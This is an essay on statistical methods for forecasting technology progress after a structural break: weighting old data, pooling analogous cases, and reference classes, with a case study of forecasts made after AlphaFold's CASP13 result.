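Window averaging and robust weights both give much lower rates than the best weight for a change of 8 points a year. Window averaging weights the new gains about as heavily as would be best if the true change were 2 points a year. That is sensible for a forecaster who suspects a break but doesn't know when it happened. It is too cautious for someone who knows that a new method arrived three years ago and has good reason to expect a large change. Technology forecasters often know the date of a break, which is generally more useful than knowing its exact size, according to Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich.

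### How the methods compare

Pesaran and Timmermann compared several methods in simulations of two related series, with 5,000 runs for each setting. In one set of runs, the influence of one series on the other changed after observation 75 of 100. They measured each method's one-step-ahead mean squared error relative to that of a forecast that ignored the break and used all the data.

When that influence doubled, using only the data after the estimated break reduced the error by 60 percent, and averaging over windows reduced it by 44 percent. When the influence rose by only half, averaging over windows did better, reducing the error by 21 percent, compared with 14 percent for using only the later data. In both cases, calculating the ideal window from the estimated date and size of the break did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in those estimates outweighed the method's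 theoretical advantage. No method was consistently best across all the settings, and the ranking depended on the size, timing and kind of break.

Pesaran and Pick's results for a series with a break in its average follow the same pattern. With 100 observations and no break, averaging over windows raised the squared forecast error by less than 1 percent of the noise variance, compared with using all the data. With a break of one standard deviation ten observations before the end, it lowered the squared error by about a third of the noise variance. In simulations, window averaging was more accurate than forecasting from data after an estimated break when the break was three quarters of a standard deviation or smaller, and less accurate when it was a full standard deviation. The change of 8 in the example is 1.3 standard deviations.

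They also tried window averaging on weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, up to November 2008. Its forecasts had a typical error about 3 percent lower than forecasts using only data after the last detected break, and the improvement was statistically significant in 40 to 45 percent of the series, depending on the version of window averaging. But averaging the last 85 weeks did almost exactly as well. Most of the benefit seems to have come from not relying on the estimated breaks, which fits the simulations.

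Boot and Pick used a much broader set of data, 130 monthly American economic and financial series, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. They estimated simple models on the previous ten years of data and used either an ordinary break test or their own to decide whether to drop the data before a break. With the simplest model, the ordinary test found a break in 22 percent of the ten-year windows and theirs in 10 percent. In windows where at least one test found a break, using their test instead of the ordinary one reduced the mean squared error by about 5 percent. With a model that used six months of past values, the reduction was 7 percent. This is good evidence that forecasters who rely on ordinary tests discard old data too readily. However, these results don't show how well either test would do against always keeping the full ten years.

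Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. Robust weights gave the largest improvement over weighting all observations equally.

### Correcting a forecast after a large miss

Economic forecasters have long responded to breaks more directly, by adding their latest error to the next forecast. They call this an intercept correction. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that forecasters once dismissed such corrections as "con adjustments", and that Hendry himself used to criticize them. The new paper extends the idea to breaks in trend.

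Suppose a measure stands at 100 on a trend line that rises by 4 a year. The forecast for next year is 104, but the result is 112, an error of 8. The forecast for the year after depends on what caused the error:

| Explanation of the error | Next forecast |
| --- | --- |
| A freak result, so the measure returns to the old line | 108 |
| A level shift, so the gap stays at 8 | 116 |
| A new trend whose lead over the old line grows more slowly each year | 120.7 |
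| A new trend whose lead grows by 8 every year | 124 |

Castle and colleagues often use the slowing version, in which the gap grows in proportion to the logarithms of 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the second gap is about 1.6 times the first. They normally treat the first large error as a one-off, correct for it, and wait for another. If the next error is larger and in the same direction, they test which kind of new trend accounts for both.

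In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) simulated a trend that changed after 80 observations. When the change in slope was at least four times the size of the noise, a test at the 1 percent significance level flagged the first new observation more than 90 percent of the time. When the change was twice the size of the noise, the test reached that rate by the second observation. After four or five observations, it detected breaks of almost any size they tried. They report that two or three periods can also be enough in more complex models, and give British demand for money after a 1984 tax law as their example.

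This is much faster than the test on yearly gains because Castle and colleagues assume a different kind of random variation. In their simulations, measurements scatter around a fixed line. The gap caused by a break grows every year while the scatter stays the same size, so the break soon stands out. The example of yearly gains instead uses a random walk with drift, in which random changes accumulate along with the effect of the break. That model did better on Farmer and Lafond's cost data, so the slower detection times are the safer guide for technologies. A random-walk forecast also starts from the latest value, which already includes a level shift, so adding the last error again would count the jump twice.

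Castle and colleagues tested their method on British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, when annual inflation rose above 9 percent and the Bank of England made large forecast errors. They worked month by month, using only the information available at the time. The method detected most changes in trend after two large errors, and one set of forecasts correctly followed inflation over its peak and down again for 16 months. These results are impressive, although the researchers already knew the history when they chose the method and the example. They also warn that a trend estimated from a single error can make forecasts worse if the error came from an outlier, a mismeasurement or a level shift. A level shift is one of the most likely causes of a forecast error after a breakthrough.

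### Do results from economics apply to technologies?

If gains are independent and equally variable before and after the break, the formulas for the threshold and the best weight need only averages and variances, so they apply to short records as well as long ones. The tests' critical values also assume either normally distributed gains or a long record, but a technology's record is often short and its gains are often not normally distributed. A best-so-far score can never fall, so it typically has many small or zero gains and a few large ones. If its gains were normally distributed with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, a quarter of them would be negative.

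The average gain estimated from a short new record also depends heavily on the last measurement. The average yearly gain is the last score minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the scores in between don't affect it. If a measurement error makes the last score 6 points too high, an average over three years is 2 points a year too high.

The economic comparisons mostly test forecasts one period ahead, whereas technology forecasters often look five or ten years ahead. In the simple model, a method that estimates the rate better also forecasts better at every horizon, so the methods should rank the same at longer horizons. However, a wrong rate causes a much larger forecast error over ten years, and another break is more likely in that time, while these methods assume there won't be one.

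A technology's pace can also change far more than it usually does in the series these studies cover, as it did for light intensity when the laser arrived. After a change that large, the best weight on the old record is close to zero, so calculating it is of little use. The formulas are most useful when the new rate is two or three times the old one and yearly gains vary a lot, as in the example.

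In those cases the result depends mainly on *d*, which cannot be estimated reliably from a few new gains. A forecaster can instead base *d* on the typical size of rate changes in similar technologies. If those changes were usually about 4 points a year in either direction, the weight on the three new gains would fall from 0.85 to 0.60, and the estimated rate from 10.8 to 8.8.

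## What do analogous cases add, and how should they be chosen?

A forecaster can learn from the records of similar technologies how much rates typically change, and also which way and how far they tended to move after a jump. The forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give this evidence relative to the few results from the technology itself.

George Duncan, Wilpen Gorr and Janusz Szczypula developed a method for this problem called Bayesian pooling. A Bayesian forecaster starts from an estimate based on other evidence and revises it as the target's own data come in. Their 1993 paper, *Bayesian Forecasting for Seemingly Unrelated Time-Series*, applied the method to income tax revenue in 40 school districts of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each district had only 15 yearly figures, and a recession can make the older ones misleading. But a recession affects all the districts at about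 the same time, so each year provides 40 observations of its effect instead of one.

### How pooling works

The forecaster first groups series that should behave alike. *Segmentation Approaches for the Identification of Analogies in a Forecasting Context* (Lu, 2018) describes grouping them by similar past movements, similar fitted models, or shared causes, such as the same state tax policy.

The next step is to put the series on one scale, because a large district collects far more tax than a small one. Duncan and colleagues subtract each series' average and divide by its standard deviation. This preserves the timing of rises and falls, which matters for tax revenue, but it is a bad way to compare speeds because it makes any two straight upward trends of the same length equally steep. To compare speeds, a forecaster can instead divide each case's rate after its jump by its rate before. Multiplying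 the technology's own earlier rate by the ratio from analogous cases then gives a forecast that still uses its old record. If analogous cases moved 1.75 times as fast after their jumps, a technology that used to gain 4 points a year should now gain about 7.

The forecaster then estimates the group's current rate by treating the members' figures for each year as repeated measurements of the same thing, so that one unusual figure has little influence. Duncan and colleagues separately estimate the target's rate from its own data, using a method that calculates how likely each surprising figure is to be an outlier, a level shift or a rate change. They then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

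### How much weight should the target's own record get?

Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true rates among the analogous cases. If the target is a typical member of the group, the group's average will miss the target's true rate by about *t*. The target's own average misses by luck alone, with a variance of *s*²/*n*₂, where *s* is the standard deviation of a single gain and *n*₂ is the number of new gains. The best weight on the target's own new record is

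*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*₂)

and the rest goes to the group's average. This is the same trade-off between bias and variance as with old data.

Suppose analogous cases gained an average of 7 points a year after their jumps, with *t* = 3. The target has made three gains since its jump, averaging 12 points, with *s* = 6. The weight on its own record is 9/(9 + 12), or 0.43, and the estimated rate is about 9.1 points a year. With twelve gains and the same average, the weight would be 9/(9 + 3), or 0.75, and the rate about 10.8.

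The group adds as much information as *s*²/*t*² years of the target's own data, which here is four years. That number is the same however long the target's record is, so the group helps a lot in year three and much less in year twelve. Pooling lowers the typical error of the estimated rate from 3.5 points a year to 2.3 when the target has three gains, but only from 1.7 to 1.5 when it has twelve.

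### What if the analogous cases disagree?

When the cases had very different outcomes, their average is of little use for predicting the next case. In the table, the three new gains and the group average of 7 stay the same, and only the spread among the cases changes.

| Spread of true rates (*t*) | Group is worth | Weight on the target's new gains | Estimated rate | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
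| 1 | 36 years of own data | 0.08 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4 years | 0.43 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1 year | 0.75 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | About 4 months | 0.89 | 11.5 | 3.3 |

A forecaster has to estimate *t*, and the standard deviation of the analogous cases' average gains is too large an estimate because it includes luck. Suppose there are five cases with five gains each, and gains vary as much within each case as in the target. Luck alone then gives each average a variance of 36/5, or 7.2. If the five averages have a standard deviation of 4, their variance is 16. Subtracting 7.2 leaves 8.8, so *t* is about 3.

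Five cases are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. A 95 percent range around that estimate runs from no real difference between the cases to a *t* of about 11, and across that range the estimated rate for the target varies from 7 to 11.6. This imprecision accounts for most of the uncertainty about how far to trust a handful of analogies, and no formula removes it. The forecaster has to judge from what is known about the cases whether they should have behaved alike.

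Wide disagreement among the cases sometimes means that the group contains two kinds. Suppose half the cases slowed to almost exactly 1 point a year and half sped up to 13. The average is 7 and the spread is 6, so the formula gives 10.8. But no case moved at close to 7 points a year. The target's three new gains average 12, and a fast case is about 150 times as likely as a slow one to produce such gains. The forecast should therefore be close to 13, which is above both the group's average and the target's own. If the three gains had averaged 8, the target would have about a 73 percent chance of being a fast case. It would then be more useful to forecast 13 and state a one-in-four risk of 1 than to give any single number in between.

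### How much has pooling helped?

Duncan and colleagues found that pooling school districts gave more accurate forecasts than applying the same method to each district alone. Pooling helped more when histories were shorter, when forecasts reached further ahead, and when districts were more sensitive to the business cycle. The effects of history length and forecast horizon follow from the formula. In the example with three new gains, pooling lowers the typical forecast error by about 7 percent one year ahead and by about 25 percent ten years ahead. The reduction is smaller at one year because most of the error in a short forecast comes from luck in the coming year, rather than from error in the estimated rate, which is the main source of error in a long forecast.

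Lu found a similar pattern in income tax liability for 208 counties in Maryland, New York, Ohio and Oregon. The forecasts covered 2005 to 2007 and used data up to 2004, including more than three years after the start of a recession. Forecasting each county separately did best one year ahead, but pooling did best two and three years ahead, provided the counties were grouped using both their past figures and their states.

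Lu also simulated 30 series of three kinds, which grew steadily, slowed or turned downwards. They looked similar at first, as technologies might just after a jump. Groups based on both past movements and a known cause were closer to the true groups than those based on only one of these, and they generally gave better forecasts. This held when Lu picked the best grouping with hindsight. When the procedure had to pick a grouping from past data, at least one simple method that ignored the other series beat it at the three highest of five noise levels.

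Watson (2025) describes a model that pulls related series towards common values and gives more weight to recent data and less to outliers. Watson calls its performance promising on monthly data for employment in the 50 American states, industrial production in 16 European countries and inflation in 17 American sectors. Because the model combines several features, that assessment doesn't show how much pulling the series towards common values contributed.

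Pooling is especially attractive after a break because new data from other series that share the new rate reduce the effect of luck, as old data do, but without adding bias. *Structural Breaks in Grouped Heterogeneity* (Smith, 2018) uses this idea in a method that allows the groups themselves to change at the break. The method forecast inflation in 20 American industries significantly better than a range of popular methods.

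However, none of this evidence comes from technologies that jumped at different times. Districts, counties and states go through the same recession, so a forecaster studying one can see the current shock's effects in the others. After a breakthrough, the forecaster usually has cases that jumped years or decades earlier, for different reasons, and these can differ from each other far more than two Ohio counties do.

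### Borrowing from earlier products

Companies that launch new products face a problem closer to the technology forecaster's, since they have no sales record and must rely on the records of products launched years before. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested this approach with American sales data in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*. They used 23 products launched before 1995, such as video recorders and fax machines, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones, and checked the forecasts against 210 yearly observations.

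They borrowed the shape of the sales curve through the Bass model, a standard model of how products spread. It assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others copy earlier buyers. The number of new buyers in a year is

(*p* + *q* × the share who have already bought) × the number who have not yet bought

where *p* measures initiative and *q* measures copying. Researchers usually take *p* and *q* from similar products and estimate the size of the market in some other way, such as a survey.

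All the methods Goodwin and colleagues tried tended to produce large percentage errors. Averaging several earlier products did better than relying on the single most similar one, but using more than five or six added little.

Simple arithmetic suggests why adding cases soon stops helping much. If *k* earlier cases are equally similar to the target and their rates are known exactly, a forecast from their average has a squared error of *t*²(1 + 1/*k*). The typical error is then 41 percent above its minimum with one case, 10 percent above with five and 8 percent above with six. Further cases can reduce only the remaining 8 percent, and they are usually less similar to the target, which makes *t* larger.

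The test may somewhat overstate how well analogies forecast. Goodwin and colleagues excluded earlier products if the Bass model could not fit their sales with sensible parameter values. They argue that a manager would also screen out such products, which is fair for products with faulty or strange records. But a manager can't screen the new product this way, and its sales may turn out to be strange too.

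Analogous cases help more when the technology being forecast has some record of its own and the cases are very similar to it. *An analogical approach to the long term forecasting of major new product* (1989) used the first four or six years of colour television sales in Western European countries, together with an estimated shape for the rest of the curve, to forecast sales three and five years ahead, and reports encouraging results. But the product was the same in every country, and few breakthroughs have such a close analogy.

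### Borrowing forecast errors

A forecaster can also use the errors in similar past forecasts to adjust a new one. Bent Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasting for infrastructure works this way. Under the British rule for roads and railways, the planner estimates the cost from the project's own details, then adds a percentage based on the cost overruns of finished projects.

Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 procedure is closer to Bayesian pooling. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate and then moves it towards the average of the reference class, moving it further when intuitive estimates of that kind have been poor predictors. Kahneman's textbook team could have used this procedure after hearing how similar teams had fared.

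Flyvbjerg's correction is useful because planners err in a consistent direction, partly from optimism and partly because a low estimate helps get a project approved. Forecasters who extend a trend after a breakthrough have no such well-documented bias. Extrapolating the jump tends to produce forecasts that are too high, while extrapolating the old trend may produce forecasts that are too low, so a single percentage correction would not suit both.

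Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs uses pooled data from different technologies to estimate how forecast errors grow with the horizon, but gives each technology its own average yearly change and volatility. The researchers tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date using only the data available then. They forecast each technology's cost from a few years of data, compared the forecast with the actual cost, and divided the error by that technology's volatility. After this adjustment, errors from very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

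In the simplest version of their model, a forecast *h* years ahead from *m* yearly changes has an expected squared error, measured in units of the squared estimated volatility, of

((*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3)) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first bracket covers error in the estimated volatility, and the second covers future random variation and error in the estimated rate. With five changes, the typical error ten years ahead is about 7.7 times the estimated yearly volatility, compared with 5.5 times if the volatility were known exactly. With three changes the formula divides by zero, because a technology can look far steadier over three years than it is. When the new record is that short, there is good reason to estimate at least the volatility from similar technologies.

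The hindcast errors were larger than this simple version predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Allowing for these runs made the model fit much better, but Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of that effect partly by matching the same errors, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

Their success does not directly support borrowing a rate. Long-run rates differ widely between technologies. Transistor counts have grown by about 40 percent a year, while solar module prices have fallen by about 10 percent a year. A group that contains both has such a large *t* that its average is no more informative than a small amount of a technology's own data. A forecaster can still use the group to decide how wide the range should be.

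### Do experts pick useful analogies?

Often there are no comparable numbers, so the forecaster has to ask people what similar situations they know of. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a procedure in which experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the target, and match each one's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts can't adjust it.

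Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the procedure on eight conflicts in which experts had to predict the decisions people made. Experts who didn't use the procedure were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while those who used it were right 46 percent of the time. Among those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 percent of forecasts were right.

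The last figure is harder to interpret than the other two, because those experts selected themselves. They may have known more about the subject, or the conflicts that reminded people of several others may have been easier to predict. A related thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that expertise had no apparent effect on accuracy, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. It also found that 62 percent of forecasts were right when people role-played the conflict, compared with 45 percent when they used analogies.

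These experiments asked people to choose between a few possible decisions. An analogy good enough to suggest that progress will continue may still be useless for choosing between 7 and 12 points a year. The procedure does deal with people's tendency to choose analogies badly, which affects both kinds of forecast. Goodwin and colleagues cite research showing that people favour cases that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar, and that their first choice can keep influencing them even after they see a better one.

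### Choosing the cases

When choosing analogous cases, the cause of the jump matters more than its size. By AI Impacts' measure, the *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop Atlantic flight made jumps of similar size, but shipbuilders went back to smaller ships while aircraft kept getting faster. Grouping the two by the size of their jumps would have been almost no help in predicting what followed.

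Cases should also have the same remaining bottleneck as the technology being forecast. Transatlantic aircraft and intercontinental missiles had jumps with a similar cause, since both came from reaching a sufficient range, but afterwards more speed was much use only in aircraft. Before choosing cases, the forecaster should write down what stands between the latest result and the next one, such as a physical limit, a shortage of data or a lack of buyers.

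The effort behind the progress has to be comparable too. If an earlier technology doubled its yearly gain while its budget tripled, that is no reason to expect the target technology to do the same on a flat budget. Where spending figures exist, the forecaster can compare progress per unit of spending and forecast spending separately. Where they don't, it is better to leave out cases with a funding boom, unless the target is likely to have one too.

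The list of analogous cases should include failures, which are easy to miss because technologies that stalled leave fewer articles, datasets and enthusiasts. Suppose ten technologies made a similar jump, after which seven gained 10 points a year and three gained nothing. The average gain is 7 points a year. Someone who finds only the seven that kept improving gets an average of 10 and sees no variation, which makes the wrong average look reliable. Some failures can't be included in an average. Kahneman's expert recalled that about 40 percent of textbook teams never finished, and a forecast using that fact should state the chance of never finishing separately from the time that finishers needed.

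The forecaster should write down the rule for including cases, collect every case that meets it, and only then look up the later rates, or preferably have someone else look them up. The rule should also state the period over which to measure. Otherwise the forecaster could choose between the laser's rapid early rate and its much slower long-run rate.

Strict rules leave few cases, but a few close cases usually give a better forecast than many looser ones. By the arithmetic for averaging *k* cases, two close cases with *t* = 3 give a typical error of 3.7 points a year, while twenty looser ones with *t* = 6 give 6.1. Even if *t* were only 4 for the looser cases, the twenty would do slightly worse than the two. However, two cases provide almost no evidence about *t*, so the forecaster can't check from the data that they are close.

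### Can a forecaster pick a class to suit any conclusion?

Every technology belongs to many classes. The 1919 Atlantic flight was an ocean crossing, an advance in aviation and an expensive one-off project. The record of ocean crossings implied that speeds would barely rise, the record of aircraft implied that they would nearly double by 1938, and the record of other expensive one-off projects, like the *Great Eastern*, would have implied that progress would stall. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and critics of analogies argue that it lets forecasters choose whichever class supports the conclusion they already hold.

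The choice of reference class can change a forecast a lot, even if every class is defensible. Suppose six reasonable classes have averages that scatter around 7 points a year with a standard deviation of 3. The highest average will typically be about 10.8 and the lowest about 3.2. Suppose also that three new gains average 12 and get a weight of 0.43, with the remaining weight on the class average. Using the same correct formula, an optimist who picks the highest class forecasts 11.3 points a year, and a pessimist who picks the lowest forecasts 7.0.

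More data on the candidate cases don't necessarily settle which ones to choose. Forecasters of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can compare years by maps, time series and many physical variables, but *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* reports that they disagree about which criteria identify the closest past years. Close matches are scarce, and seemingly minor differences between two years quickly become large.

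Forecasters who avoid analogies have the same freedom, because choosing a window of past data is also choosing a reference class, made up of the technology's own earlier years. In the invented example of test scores, simple formulas applied to the same seven scores gave forecasts from 69 to 88, depending on the formula and how many years of scores it used. But the fact that both approaches share this fault doesn't make the choice of analogous cases any less arbitrary.

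Fixing the rule for choosing cases in advance is a better reply, because it stops a forecaster from trying six classes and reporting only one. A forecaster can still write the rule with the answer already in mind, which is easy when the cases are famous, since most people who would think of including the *Great Eastern* know what happened to it.

Forecasters can also keep several classes and count the disagreement between them as part of the spread. If three defensible classes average 4, 7 and 10, the variance between them is 6. Adding 6 to the *t*² of 9 within each class raises the weight on the target's own three gains from 0.43 to 0.56, and the estimated rate from 9.1 to 9.8. The more the classes disagree, the less the forecast relies on all of them. The same reasoning applies to El Niño, where small differences grow quickly and make *t* very large.

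A forecaster can also choose the class by its past performance. Lu's procedure picked the grouping that best forecast the latest known figure, but it had trouble when the data were noisy, because one figure is a weak test. Three new results from a technology don't provide a much stronger test. A forecaster can do better by checking whether classes chosen in the same way would have predicted what followed older jumps.

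The choice of class matters less as the target's own results accumulate. The optimist and the pessimist differ by 4.3 points a year after three new gains, and by 1.9 after twelve with the same average.

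## How did forecasts fare after AlphaFold's first jump?

Protein structure prediction offers a test of these choices. In December 2018 AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, easily won a long-running contest, and a researcher in the field soon published a numerical forecast. The next round of the contest, two years later, showed how far off the forecast was.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape is slow, so they would like to compute it. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well they can do this. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose measured shapes are not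 yet public, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing who made them. CASP13, the 2018 round, drew 98 groups from 21 countries. Its hardest targets, called free modelling targets, have no detectable relative of known shape for a program to copy.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of the chain's amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom). For example, percentages of 30, 50, 70 and 90 give a score of 60. A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. A model that scores above about 50 has the overall fold right, and one above about 75 also has many of the atomic details right.

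### How far above trend was AlphaFold?

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered CASP13 with his own program, described the record in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). The best average score on free modelling targets hardly moved for about ten years before CASP10 (2012), edged up at CASP11, and rose sharply at CASP12 (2016).

The revival came from using evolution as evidence of a protein's shape. When two amino acids are close together in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other. Programs therefore line up versions of a protein from many species and look for positions that change together.

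The blog post *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018) gives the best average score as 40 before AlphaFold and about 58 with it. AlQuraishi put AlphaFold's gain at about 1.8 times the average gain from CASP10 to CASP12, which implies an average of about 10 points a round. That trend would have put the best score at 50, roughly what the second-placed group achieved, and AlphaFold beat the trend by 8 points.

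How far AlphaFold jumped ahead of the trend depends on how much of the earlier record is counted. Leaving out the flat decade gives an average gain of 10 points a round, so AlphaFold made 3.6 years of progress in two years and was 1.6 years ahead. Including that decade lowers the average to about 2.9 points a round and puts AlphaFold about 10.6 years ahead, just enough for AI Impacts to call it a discontinuity.

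Over a very short window, AlphaFold's result no longer looks like a jump. AlQuraishi noted that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large as AlphaFold's, although it made few headlines. By these figures, the best score rose by roughly 2 points in 2014, 18 in 2016 and 18 in 2018. The precision of programs that predict which amino acids touch, an intermediate measure, followed a similar path. It had stayed at around 20 percent for many years. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best precision then reached 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018, when several groups did about equally well. Anyone dating the break by the method rather than the headlines would have put it at 2016 or a little earlier.

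### What did AlQuraishi forecast?

AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend, adjusted for AlphaFold, continued, the problem might count as solved in two more rounds, or four years. By "solved" he meant getting the overall fold right, with a mean score of about 85. Going from 58 to 85 in two rounds takes 13.5 points a round, close to the average of about 12.7 for the last three gains. He therefore seems to have averaged the jump with earlier gains and extended that trend.

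The table compares his forecast with other forecasts someone could have made from the same scores. The inputs are approximate, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

| What the forecaster extends | Points a round | Score in 2020 | Score in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old line, treating AlphaFold's lead as gains brought forward | 10, from 50 | 60 | 70 |
| The average rate since about 2002, from AlphaFold's score | 2.9 | 61 | 64 |
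| The 2012–2016 rate, from AlphaFold's score | 10 | 68 | 78 |
| AlQuraishi's adjusted trend | 13.5 | 72 | 85 |
| AlphaFold's own gain, repeated | 18 | 76 | 94 |

At the 2012–2016 rate, the score would have reached 85 by about 2024, only one round later than AlQuraishi's forecast. Including the flat decade moves the date to about 2037. The forecast date therefore depended much more on how far back the data went than on whether they included AlphaFold.

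AlQuraishi attached several caveats to his forecast. He wanted readers to take his unit of "one CASP" of progress with "a mountainful of salt", because it came from only a few recent rounds. Average scores also depend on how hard the targets are, although the difficulty had been fairly stable. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, since researchers were not producing new protein structures any faster, so a program could not count on more data. On GDT_HA, a stricter version of the score, AlphaFold had reached only about 40, up from 27, and repeating that gain twice would bring it to 66.

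AlQuraishi also explained the jump in a way that made a repeat seem less likely. Earlier programs mostly predicted whether two amino acids touched, then passed those predictions to a separate folding program. AlphaFold predicted how probable each distance was for every pair, turned those probabilities into something like an energy, and adjusted the chain to minimize that energy. Jinbo Xu's group had also predicted distances, but its folding step was simple. Yang Zhang's group, which placed second, had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only contact predictions. AlQuraishi thought the field might otherwise have needed until CASP14 to benefit from both advances, which AlphaFold had delivered at once. He also pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, so its engineering might not add as much again.

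Nobody at the time appears to have published a dated forecast based on the rate of progress in other deep learning projects. The closest was automatic-ally's remark that machine learning might "eventually" take over protein folding, which gave no date. In the same post, automatic-ally observed that about two more gains of AlphaFold's size would bring the score close to 100, but that calculation used only AlphaFold's own gain.

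### What happened at CASP14?

DeepMind returned in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, whose median score over all targets was 92.4. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, according to AlQuraishi's second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, compared with about a third of targets for the first AlphaFold in its round. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. By their measure of difficulty, the targets were harder than in the previous few rounds.

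Even the highest forecast in the table, 76, was probably much too low, though by less than its gap from AlphaFold 2's 92.4. The forecasts use AlQuraishi's original measure, the average score on free modelling targets, whereas 92.4 is the median for all targets, including easier ones. On the difficult targets, 86 percent of AlphaFold 2's models scored above 70.

Some people quoted the 2018 essay as proof that AlQuraishi had foreseen this, and he replied that he "most certainly had not". When he heard that DeepMind would claim a solution, he guessed a median score of about 80. In 2018 he had also expected, without writing it down, that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. He had expected the typical error in position to have a median of 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020.

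He added that 4 ångströms by 2022 would have been about right judging by the next-best group. His trend line was therefore a reasonable forecast for the rest of the field but a poor one for the best program. Before 2018, the two had improved so closely together that nobody needed to distinguish them. Once a newcomer with far more resources arrives, a forecaster has to specify whether the forecast is for the best program or the rest of the field.

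### Were other deep learning projects a better guide?

DeepMind's Go programs kept improving quickly after they first beat a professional player. A forecaster who expected AlphaFold to follow the same pattern in 2018 would have predicted another large gain soon, and would have been right. The analogy had some causal basis, because DeepMind still had money, computing power and a team with two more years to work. AlQuraishi, by contrast, treated DeepMind's arrival mainly as a one-time boost. The Go programs were better evidence of whether DeepMind's gains would continue than twenty years of CASP scores, nearly all of which came from small academic groups.

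However, AlphaFold 2 was a redesign. Like most of its rivals, the first AlphaFold reduced the aligned sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, predicted distances from them, and folded the protein in a separate step. AlphaFold 2 kept the raw sequences and returned to them repeatedly, using its latest distance estimates to select which sequences to use next. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, so that errors in the final shape could be used to correct every earlier step. The 2020 score therefore reflects a second jump and gives little evidence of how fast the original method would have improved.

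I don't think this justifies the lower forecasts. Large gains in this field had been coming from new methods: better statistics in 2016, deep networks in 2018 and the redesign in 2020. Anyone forecasting the score four years ahead has to allow for possible redesigns as well as improvements to the current program. Two or three rounds are very little evidence for estimating how often redesigns come and how much they help.

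The idea of training the whole system together was also public in 2018. AlQuraishi had built a program that worked this way, and so had John Ingraham and colleagues. AlQuraishi's program did poorly at CASP13, partly because it used much less evolutionary information than its rivals, so its score didn't show how well the idea could work with full alignments.

The case for analogies is weaker once a forecaster has to choose which deep learning project to use. Go looks like the obvious choice now partly because it gives the right answer, but image recognition was at least as famous an example. Deep learning took the lead on ImageNet, the best-known image recognition test, in 2012, and accuracy then improved over many years. AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold 2 to having the ImageNet accuracies of 2020 in 2012. A forecaster guided by image recognition would therefore have expected the last stretch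 to take about eight years, which is close to AlQuraishi's own unpublished guess and much longer than it took.

There are also no forecasts to score. Suppose that someone relying on analogies would have given a 20 percent chance of a solution by 2020, and someone relying on the old rate of progress would have given 5 percent. The result would then favour analogies by four to one, enough to raise a person's confidence in them from 50 to 80 percent. But both figures are made up after the fact, and the same result would hardly matter if they were 8 and 5 percent.

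### Did later tasks follow the same course?

Later CASP rounds also test the forecasts, and some come closer to a fair comparison because the analogy was already on record. For single proteins, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a small improvement at CASP15 in 2022 and almost none at CASP16 in 2024, apart from fewer bad predictions. For most proteins, the remaining disagreement between predicted and measured shapes is probably due to measurement error. Forecasting a stall was right this time, and this ceiling on measurable accuracy was enough on its own to justify the forecast.

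Other tasks still had much room for improvement. In December 2020, AlQuraishi argued that most related problems, including the structure of complexes (several proteins bound together), had become matters of engineering, because researchers now knew a solution was possible. He gave no date for solving them and warned that some might take more work than the original problem. The table shows how the main tasks stood by 2024.

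| Task | After deep learning arrived | Position at CASP16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single proteins | Large gain in 2018, another in 2020 | Near the limit of measurement |
| Protein complexes | Huge gain in 2022 | Small or moderate further gain |
| RNA | No clear gain | Poor unless a related structure is known |
| Proteins with small molecules, such as drugs | Much better than a traditional method | About half of AlphaFold 3's results accurate enough for chemists |
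| Molecules with several shapes | Some promising results in 2022 | Mostly poor |

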